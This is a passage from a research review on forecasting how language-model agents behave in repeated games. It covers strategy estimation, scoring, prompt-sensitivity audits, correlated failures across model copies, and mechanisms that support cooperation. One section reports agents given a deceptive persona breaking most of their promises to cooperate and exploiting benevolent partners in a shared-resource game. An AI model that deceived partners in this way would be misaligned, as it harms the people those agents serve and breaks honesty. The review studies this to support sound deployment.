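| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

WSLS scores zero on both numbers because it responds to the combination of the two players' last moves, which a third number measures. That third number was 0.17 for Claude and close to zero for the others.

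In all five models, the agent's own last move had more weight than its partner's, though for Claude the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Qwen even cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated, whereas tit-for-tat reciprocates cooperation.

These weights don't show that the agents were reacting to their own moves, because Han and colleagues pooled players with different personas. Qwen cooperated in 7.2 percent of moves when told that it was cooperative and in 79.8 percent when told that it was selfish. If each player cooperated at its persona's rate and ignored the history, a player that had just cooperated would probably be a "selfish" one, so it would cooperate again 74 percent of the time. A player that had just defected would cooperate next only 20 percent of the time. The own-move weight would then be 0.54 even though no player was reacting to its last move,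 so much of Qwen's 0.75 could come from pooling the two personas.

If the forecaster doesn't know an agent's persona, the pooled weights will help predict the agent's next move, because its last move is evidence about its persona. But they would poorly predict the effect of making the agent defect once, since that wouldn't change its persona. A deployer who knows the persona, language and payoffs should estimate the four probabilities for that combination alone.

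Sometimes the last round has no detectable effect on the next move. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in rock-paper-scissors. In 63 of 126 model runs, and for 36 of 90 people, the next move depended detectably on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. Each model run lasted only 50 rounds, so the tests could easily have missed weak effects.

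### Searching for a program that predicts play

Both methods above assume that the agent looks back one round. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead used AlphaEvolve to search for the form of the rule. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores.

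The data came from games of rock-paper-scissors. Four language models each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots with exploitable habits, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. The data also included 129,087 choices from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played the same bots.

The search began with a program that gave every move the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given earlier programs with their scores and proposed a change. Software then fitted the new program's numerical parameters (at most ten) and scored the program on how well it predicted play and how simple its code was. The best programs became starting points for further changes.

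Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the games and kept the other half for testing. Their score is a normalised likelihood, essentially the typical probability that a program gave to the move the player actually made, so higher is better. They compared the programs with three baselines:

| Baseline | How it predicts the next move | Result on held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | One third for each move | Scores 0.333; the programs did better for all four models and for people |
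| Learning model | Players favor moves that have paid off after similar recent rounds, and anticipate the opponent | The programs did better for all four models and for people |
| Neural network | Learns patterns from the sequence of moves, with no theory built in | The programs did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and about equally well for GPT-OSS-120B and people |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simplest program within 0.005 of the best score reached 0.491. When the experimenters multiplied the game's payoffs by ten, this program scored 0.462, and its lead over the equilibrium was about four fifths as large as before.

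The programs are short enough to read. The ones that model people and GPT-OSS-120B count how often the opponent has played each move. The ones that model the two Gemini models count which move the opponent tends to play after each of its own moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses the previous two moves. This fits the win rates, since GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models beat the bots more often than people did. But a program can predict an agent's moves well without working the way the agent does, and Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about the agents.

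The form of one stronger model's program also suited the other stronger models. Using it in place of a model's own program, with the parameters refitted, caused a loss of at most 0.017. The program for people predicted the language models significantly worse than the models' own programs did, so a forecaster shouldn't simply borrow a model of human play.

The test was easier than forecasting a new deployment because the held-out games were against the same 15 bots, and Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters on half of those games before scoring it on the other half. They also reported the best of three searches, chosen by its score on the held-out games. The results show that the form of a program carries over to new games of the same kind, but not that it would predict play against an unfamiliar opponent without new data. Players also can't cooperate in rock-paper-scissors,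 so a forecaster would have to run a new search on prisoner's dilemma games.

### Fixed depths of reasoning

Level-k models classify players by how far ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. When the players know which round is last, each level adds one step of backward induction. If level 0 plays GRIM in a ten-round game, level 1 defects only in round ten and level 2 defects from round nine. Gemini 3 Pro, whose cooperation dropped to zero only in round ten of Affonso's games, roughly resembles a level-1 player.

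Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a language model picks a level of reasoning to suit the type of game and then sticks to it. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player chooses 33.3 and a level-2 player chooses 22.2. People's choices average about 37 and are spread over several levels, while each model's choices clustered at one or two values. Larger models mostly chose lower numbers, but the largest chose 44.4 at every temperature. That is two steps of reasoning from 100 but less than one step from 50, so the level a forecaster assigns depends on the assumed starting point.

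Teo also ran a ten-round public goods game with four players, who could each contribute up to 20 tokens a round. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the end of the game was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed. But when the prompt announced the last round, it kept contributing as before at all but one of the temperatures tested. This suggests that it distinguished between the two types of game without working backward from the last round.

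Flat contributions are limited evidence that an agent would contribute the same amount whatever the others did. When Teo told the largest model what the others contributed on average, its own contribution rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from them, much as people's do. If several players who respond this way start with similar contributions, their contributions will change little, even though each player is responding to the others.

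The assumption of limited depth fits frontier models less well. Teo notes that some of them defect in the last round, and the win rates of GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models rose quickly as they learned the bots' habits. The programs that Wang and colleagues found for these models are level 1 in that they predict the opponent from its past moves but don't account for the opponent possibly predicting them. Their predictions still change during the game, so a forecaster who assumes limited depth shouldn't also assume that the agent has stopped learning.

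### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster comparing these methods needs to score the predicted probabilities, not just the accuracy of the predicted moves. If an agent cooperates 90 percent of the time, forecasts of 51, 90 and 99 percent cooperation all count as predicting "cooperate" and are all 90 percent accurate, even though the 99 percent forecast understates the rate of defection by a factor of ten.

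Log loss separates them. For each move, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the agent cooperates with probability p and the forecast is q, the average penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

For the agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time:

| Forecast of cooperation | Penalty when it cooperates | Penalty when it defects | Average |
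|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |

A lower log loss is better. The 99 percent forecast does slightly better in nine moves out of ten and much worse in the tenth. The average loss is lowest when the forecast q equals the true probability p, so a forecaster does best by reporting p. Even that forecast scores 0.325, because the agent's randomness limits how low log loss can go, just as it limits accuracy.

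The Brier score, another common choice, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The average score is 0.090 for the 90 percent forecast and 0.098 for the 99 percent forecast, so the Brier score hardly penalises the overconfidence. Log loss is better if rare defections are a concern.

Log loss gives a forecast of 100 percent an infinite penalty if it is wrong. The raw frequency would produce this forecast for a model that cooperated in 50 of 50 test queries. One remedy, which Han and colleagues used in one of their checks, amounts to adding half a cooperation and half a defection to the counts. The forecast becomes 50.5/51, or 99.0 percent, and the penalty for a single defection is then about 4.6.

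The gaps between averages also show how many moves a comparison needs. The 90 percent forecast beats the 99 percent forecast by 0.145 a move, so if the moves are independent, about 21 of them will typically make the observed play 20 times as likely under the 90 percent forecast. Reaching the same ratio between the 90 and 95 percent forecasts takes about 145 moves.

### What to hold out and what to beat

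A forecaster should hold out whole games for testing, including both players' moves, because rounds from the same game aren't independent. In the games that Han and colleagues ran, about 60 percent of Qwen's and Grok's ten-move records were all cooperation or all defection. If a game's rounds are split between the training and test data, a flexible model can identify the game and fill in the missing moves, so it would score well without having learned anything about new games.

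A forecaster who wants to predict play at new payoffs should choose some of the tested payoffs and hold out every game played at them, much as Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did with human players. The forecaster should use only the remaining games to choose the model's form and fit its parameters. The held-out games should be used only once, because trying twenty models on them and reporting the best is in effect training on them.

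Four simple forecasts are worth beating:

| Baseline | Forecast for the next move |
|---|---|
| Average rate | The agent's overall cooperation rate in the training games |
| Repetition | The agent's last move, with the probability that it repeated moves in training |
| Reciprocity | The partner's last move, with the probability that the agent copied it in training |
| Four rates | The agent's cooperation rate after CC, CD, DC or DD |

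All of these models need a separate rate for the first round. For Qwen and Grok, predicting that the agent will repeat its previous move is a hard baseline to beat, because it correctly predicts every move after the first round in the 60 percent of records where the agent never changes its move. Only 8.6 percent of Claude's records are like that. The game-theoretic equilibrium is a poor baseline in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, because it predicts defection with certainty and gets an infinite penalty as soon as anyone cooperates.

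How much a model gains over a baseline depends on the partners in the test. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its partner defected. If the partner defects half the time, forecasting the average rate gives a log loss of 0.693, while using the two separate rates gives 0.221 (lower is better). If the partner always cooperates, both methods forecast 92.8 percent and score 0.259. A test with only cooperative partners would therefore suggest that tracking the partner adds nothing.

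A forecaster can check whether a gain is more than luck by subtracting one model's log loss from the other's in each held-out game and seeing how consistent the differences are. Wang and colleagues compared models game by game in this way. They also offer a sensible rule for choosing between models that score about the same, which is to take the simplest one whose score is within a small, preset distance of the best.

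## Checking the forecast under new wording, new partners and new model versions

A forecast that does well on held-out games has been tested only with the prompt, partners and model used to build it. In deployment, someone will edit the prompt, a new customer will bring a different agent, and the developer will replace the model. Any of these changes can affect how an agent plays, even if the payoffs stay the same.

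### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which changes matter, a tester first runs the game many times with the exact prompt that the agent will use. The tester then changes one feature, such as the layout of the persona, and runs the game as many times again, keeping the payoffs, number of rounds and partner the same. If two features change at once, the tester can't tell which one mattered, and opposite effects may cancel out.

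Chance alone will produce some difference between the two sets of games, so the tester has to compare that difference with how much games vary under a single prompt. Each game counts as one observation, however many rounds it has. The tester should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, since even a trivial one becomes detectable with enough games.

Ye, Cao and colleagues tested agents in this way in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). Their follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), uses the same game settings, corrects for the number of comparisons, and measures how the effects change when agents play each other. Results that appear in both papers count as one finding rather than a replication.

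DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 played ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 30 runs per condition. The partner was either a copy of the model with the same prompt or a script that played tit-for-tat, always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The persona described a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play.

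The experimenters wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In separate experiments, they described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The results table shows how much cooperation between copies changed, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

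| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Framing: standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Framing: standard to risk | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History: largest gap between formats | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of its moves when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0 percent when it was written as a list. The same change hardly affected DeepSeek, so a tester who had checked only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

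In the history row, Gemini's gap of 13.8 points could be chance, while GPT-5.2's smaller gap of 6.2 points probably isn't, because Gemini's games varied more. Even GPT-5.2's 75-point shift has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If games vary that much, a tester needs about 200 games per layout to bring the margin down to 5 points.

The three personas also differ slightly in wording: the paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table both have a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". That might explain why Gemini's cooperation fell equally with both, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because the table had almost no effect on that model. The risk framing also changes more than tone, since it describes cooperation as "safer" even though a cooperator can end up with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1.

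GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the paragraph persona in the layout experiment. With the same persona in the framing experiment, it can't have cooperated more than 80.7 percent of the time under the standard framing, because the moral framing added 19.3 points. The published text of the standard framing includes an instruction to maximise total points, which the general prompt lacks. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made three models defect much more, so it may also explain the gap here, though nobody has tested this.

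Testing every feature on every model would be expensive, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the features most likely to affect the claim being tested. For cooperation, that means testing persona layout and framing before history format. They also recommend trying several versions of each feature. Someone who compared only the paragraph and table versions would have missed GPT-5.2's collapse.

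### Scripted partners and copies

A tester can check a prompt more cheaply and cleanly against scripted partners, but the result may not carry over to games between agents. To measure the difference, Ye and colleagues define what they call amplification:

A = size of the shift in self-play − average size of the shift against the four scripts

"Size" means absolute value, so a layout that raises cooperation with one script and lowers it with another still counts as having an effect. A is positive when the change has a larger effect between copies than against scripts, and negative when the effect is smaller.

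A small change in behavior can have a larger effect in self-play because both players have it and each reacts to the other. Suppose a new layout makes a GRIM player open with defection in 10 percent of games. Against ALLC, its cooperation rate falls by 10 points. When two copies play each other, at least one opens with defection in 19 percent of games. Those games lose almost all cooperation, so the cooperation rate falls by about 18 points.

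The measured shifts, in percentage points, were:

| Model | List: against scripts | List: self-play | List: A | Table: against scripts | Table: self-play | Table: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | +48 | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | +46 | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | −9 | 6 | 8 | +2 (could be chance) |

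All shifts are measured relative to the paragraph format. For GPT-5.2, the table format appears more disruptive than the list format in tests against scripts, but it causes almost no disruption in self-play. Tests against scripts alone would therefore have ranked the two formats incorrectly for self-play.

Interaction can't be the whole reason. In the May results, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph against a partner that always cooperates. That is the largest gap possible, so with the table it must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself, it cooperated in 97 percent of its moves with the table, and that rate couldn't have exceeded 90 percent if it had always opened with defection. Its opening moves therefore differed between the two kinds of game, and because no moves came before them, the difference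 must come from the prompt.

The prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed policy in games against scripts, and as another model with the same prompt framing in self-play. Kundu and colleagues found that many models cooperate more when told that their partner decides as they do, which may have happened here. The measure A thus combines the effect of interaction with the effect of describing the partner differently. Separating them would require giving the agent the same description in both kinds of game.

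### Messages between agents

Agents that negotiate usually exchange text as well as moves. In the noisy games Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran with Gemma 3 12B, each agent could send one sentence per round after choosing its move. These messages helped neutral agents recover from mutual defection and raised the earnings of pairs of honest agents.

How much a partner can learn from a message depends on the sender's persona. Neutral agents broke 1.1 percent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and agents with a deceptive persona broke 84 percent. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move by about 0.5 bits, and those from deceptive agents by 0.02 bits. A message that fully revealed a fifty-fifty choice would reduce it by 1 bit.

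In the two-player game, deception mostly led to mutual defection, which left both players badly off. Deception worked much better in a four-player game where each agent either harvests apples for itself or cleans up pollution for everyone. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 apples a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the average for each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver promised to clean and then harvested, and the others couldn't deny it the benefits of their cleaning without also denying them to each other. These results come from one small model, with 15 games for each pairing in the two-player game.

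In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four older open models exchange a single word. Cooperation in mixed groups rose from 0 to 96.7 percent in a stag hunt, where joining the hunt pays only if the others join too. A stag hunt rewards keeping a promise to cooperate, unlike a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Their other game was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other:

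| Pot multiplier | Contributions without messages | With messages | Average payoff without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

At the lower multiplier, messages increased contributions but reduced payoffs, which Madmoun and Lahlou attribute to exploitation and punishment. At a multiplier of 4.0, four players sharing the pot equally each get back their full contribution, so they no longer lose anything by contributing and a promise to contribute is easy to keep. A forecaster may correctly expect messages to increase cooperation and still misjudge whether the agents' owners will be better off.

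Messages may also change what agents pay attention to. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the agents' private reasoning shifted from maximising one-round payoffs towards keeping to a shared cooperative plan.

### Different and changing partners

Agents that always cooperate with copies of themselves may stop cooperating when they play another model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four older open models in 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. When the models answered without reasoning, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round of self-play, while Llama 3 8B nearly always defected. The larger models also kept cooperating with each other, but their cooperation collapsed against the 8B model, so a forecast of 100 percent cooperation based on self-play would have been badly wrong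 for those games.

When partners change from round to round, players lose the chance to reward or punish a particular player, and people cooperate much less. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses for comparison a human experiment in which the cooperation rate was 56.1 percent with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners.

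Most of the five small open models tested did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in all 100 rounds under both conditions, and Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent. Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners changed. The evidence is weak because each model seems to have played only one 100-round trial per condition. The "changing" partner also had no memory, so the two conditions differed in how the partner behaved as well as how long it stayed.

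### What survived a change of model version

Developers replace models often, so a forecaster needs to know whether old measurements still apply. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies compete until one type takes over. The simulations use the same protocol as a 2025 benchmark by Willis and colleagues, whose strategies came from two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over, with the older model's figure first.

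| Starting population and prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o, then GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, standard prompt | 4%, then 2% | 14%, then 2% |
| Equal numbers, strategies revised by the model | 16%, then 23% | 19%, then 4% |
| Equal numbers, standard prompt, 10% of moves flipped | 15%, then 24% | 16%, then 14% |
| Two thirds aggressive, standard prompt | 36%, then 12% | 66%, then 22% |
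| Two thirds aggressive, standard prompt, 10% of moves flipped | 41%, then 60% | 59%, then 52% |

Aggressive strategies remained at a general disadvantage. When all types started in equal numbers and there was no noise, aggressive strategies won less than a third of simulations for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. They would have won a third if all types did equally well. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations. Neutral strategies won slightly more often in the other two, by 4 simulations out of 500 in Claude's case. Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other 99 percent of the time, so it hardly matters which of them won.

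Both successors resisted aggressive majorities much better than their predecessors when there was no noise, but with noise Claude became less resistant, and its aggressive strategies won 60 percent of simulations, up from 41 percent.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. But the two Google models differed, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing the model. With equal numbers and the standard prompt, aggressive strategies won 14 percent of simulations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same as for Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini.

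The 500 simulations per condition make the figures look more certain than they are, because they all reuse the same 75 strategies and the same model might write a different set next time. An agent that chooses each move afresh also may not follow the strategy it would write in advance. Zúñiga Bolívar points to a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different rule for how strategies spread, in which newer models made group outcomes worse.

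### When the model recognises the game

Textbooks and papers often discuss the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may repeat what it has read about the game instead of responding to the actual payoffs. If so, its play in the laboratory may be of little help in predicting how it will act under a supply contract that never mentions a game. GPT-4o, for example, recognised a prisoner's dilemma and played tit-for-tat even though the experimenters had flipped the payoffs.

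Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested for this by disguising the game step by step while keeping its payoff structure. Their three larger models still always cooperated after the researchers removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and rescaled the payoffs, but no longer did so once neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, none of the models always cooperated in any dilemma.

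They also measured which move each model favoured after each layer. Llama 3 8B leaned towards defection for roughly the first three quarters of its layers. It then swung to a 95 percent probability of cooperating, and the last layer cut this to 39 percent. The larger models had the same late swing but a smaller final correction, which fits their higher cooperation. The swing also depended on the two words.

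Those models are old, and the constant cooperation appeared only when they answered without reasoning first. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B almost always defected. The five newer models that Pal and colleagues tested all usually cooperated in the first round, even when the options were labelled L and R. However, the payoffs were still 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a model might recognise the game from those alone.

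Gao and Raffo called the moves Blue and Yellow, and most of their models still cooperated more than people did. But Blue always meant cooperation and always came first in the list, so a model that prefers the first option would have looked just as cooperative.

In the rerun of Willis and colleagues' benchmark, one prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Compared with the standard prompt, aggressive strategies then won more often for all four models:

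| Model | Standard prompt | Disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% |

This suggests that tests with textbook wording may make agents look more cooperative than they would be in a business setting. But the models then had to translate their strategies back into the terms of the game, which could also have changed the strategies.

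A model may also recognise a game despite the disguise. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports tests with rewritten versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. Models often named the original game when the disguise was mild and much less often when it was heavy. Their results stayed largely the same, which is some evidence that they weren't just recalling memorised positions. These games have correct moves that a player can work out without guessing a partner's intentions, unlike a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

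Deployers need to know whether the model responds to the payoffs in the wording it will see in use, more than whether it recognises the game. A tester can check this by writing the deal in that wording and then changing the payoffs so that a different move becomes best. If the agent's play stays the same, a forecast based on payoffs won't work for that agent, whatever the laboratory results were.

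### What a forecast has to name

The statement "GPT-5.2 cooperates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas" predicts almost nothing, because the same model cooperated in 98 percent of moves with one persona layout and 23 percent with another. A forecast needs to specify at least these features:

| Feature | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Instructions | Full text and layout of the persona and goal, and the language |
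| Game | Payoffs as written, names and order of the options, and what the prompt says about the end |
| History | Number of past rounds shown, and their format |
| Partner | Which agent it is, how the prompt describes it, and whether it changes |
| Messages | Whether the agents can send them, and when |
| Harness | How it treats replies that it can't read |

A precise description of a game can leave out wording that affects how agents play. Liu and colleagues told agents in the prompt that there was a 99 percent chance of another round, but also that their choices might influence the other player's future decisions. The cooperation rates they report therefore apply to agents given this reminder. Jung and colleagues found that a similar hint about later rounds changed Qwen's play considerably.

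A usable forecast for GPT-5.2 would be that it will cooperate in at least 95 percent of its moves over ten announced rounds. The forecast would specify payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, moves called "Cooperate" and "Defect", a temperature of 0.3, the persona given in a paragraph, no messages between players, and a partner that the prompt describes as another model with the same instructions. It would also include the complete prompt, because adding a single sentence about maximising points may be enough to make the forecast wrong.

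## Deciding on deployment when defection is costly

A forecast that a partner will cooperate 95 percent of the time may be good enough for one deal and far too weak for another, depending on what a defection would cost. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay a supplier's agent in advance for a discount, or pay the full price on delivery. Paying in advance gains the buyer g if the supplier delivers and loses L if the supplier keeps the money and sends nothing. If the supplier defects with probability q, paying in advance is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average, which is positive only when

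q < g/(g + L).

The last column of the table gives the number of test runs needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that q is below the break-even value, if no defection occurs in any of them.

| Gain g | Loss L | Break-even chance of defection | Defection-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A partner that cooperates 95 percent of the time is worth relying on only if L is less than 19 times g.

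Both g and L are measured against the safe alternative and include the effects on later rounds. The earlier comparison of GRIM and ALLD applies the same rule, with a gain of 4 and a loss of 1. The rule is based only on averages, so a firm that a single loss would bankrupt should require a much lower q.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that defects 1 percent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without defecting. This chance first drops below 5 percent at n = 299, so a tester who sees no defections in 299 runs can claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent's defection rate is below 1 percent. If one defection turns up, the tester needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. Because 1 percent is the break-even rate, either result shows only that the deal probably doesn't lose money on average. Showing that it makes a worthwhile profit takes more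 runs.

At the prices Han and colleagues paid, 299 ten-round games would cost only about 60 cents to $10. Each run has to be a complete deal in a new conversation.

Making the runs resemble the real deals is much harder. The bound covers only the conditions the tester sampled, and even a new layout for the persona can change how an agent plays. If 2 percent of real deals use wording that makes the partner defect every time, the true defection rate is at least 2 percent, and no number of runs without that wording would reveal it.

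Often the deployer can't test the partner at all, because another firm chose its model and wrote its prompt. Then the only evidence is the record of past deals, which were probably smaller than the one the deployer is worried about. If a supplier's agent has delivered 299 orders worth $100 each, the deployer still hasn't seen how it handles an order worth $100,000.

### Many copies can fail together

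Suppose a firm's agents make 100 deals a day with g = 1 and L = 99, and each partner defects 1 percent of the time. If the partners defect independently, the firm usually sees zero, one or two defections a day, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose all the partners are copies of one model, and something makes them all defect on one day in a hundred. The defection rate is still 1 percent and the average profit is still zero, but the firm gains 100 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 9,900 on the other.

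Copies of a model can easily share such a cause. A developer may replace the model overnight, a vendor may edit the prompt that all its customers use, or the same misleading message may reach every copy. *Do Language Models Mix?* warns that copies also share habits that an opponent can exploit.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. If N agents each behave with variance σ² and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

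(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second doesn't depend on N. For partners that defect 1 percent of the time, the formula implies these standard deviations for the share of partners that defect, in percentage points:

| Correlation ρ | 100 partners | 10,000 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nearly all the benefit of spreading the risk over more than a hundred partners.

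Ross and colleagues estimated such a floor for trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them.

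They then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market rose, so agreement between agents was useful. In another version, every agent received the same eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25 to 30 percent. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Between 42 and 68 percent of orders pushed the price towards the true value, depending on the model, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral.

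*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that dealing with partners built on different models helps a deployer avoid this less than one would expect. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues for programs written by twelve models. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

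How much of this overlap is the models' fault depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models will agree more than chance predicts simply because some questions are harder. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, for example, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit for the job, and careful human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them.

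None of these experiments measured whether different models defect at the same time, so the value of ρ for defection is unknown. A deployer can still limit the total at risk. A firm that can absorb a loss of 990 should have no more than ten deals with L = 99 open at once if they all depend on the same model and prompt. Correlation also weakens the test. If an event affects every copy on the same day, 299 runs in one afternoon provide little more evidence about it than one run.

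### Changing the game instead of forecasting it

If testing can't bring q below the break-even value, the deployer can change the deal so that less depends on q. *CoopEval* compares several ways of doing this, using six models that played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The models submitted a probability for each move and software drew the moves, which avoids the models' difficulty with randomising.

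The models played a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and three other games. In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a pot that grew by half and was shared equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both earned that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earned that number plus 2, and the other earned the lower number minus 2, so each had an incentive to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with a second player, who decided whether to share the returns.

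The models played each game once with no further rules, and then under these mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability δ = 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A longer version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** each player can let a third party choose its move, following a plan that everyone has seen.
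- **Contracts:** players agree beforehand on payments between them that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, every model drafted a proposal, the players voted, and only the winning proposal took effect. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
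|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single round | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, short record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, long record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

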